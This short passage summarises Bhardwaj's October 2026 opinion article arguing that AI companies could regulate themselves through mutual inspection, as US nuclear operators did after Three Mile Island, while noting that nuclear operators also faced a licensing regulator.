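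In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies could follow nuclear operators in regulating themselves, because each is vulnerable to the others' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. AI companies have a similar shared interest, but the nuclear operators also faced a government regulator that could revoke their licences.
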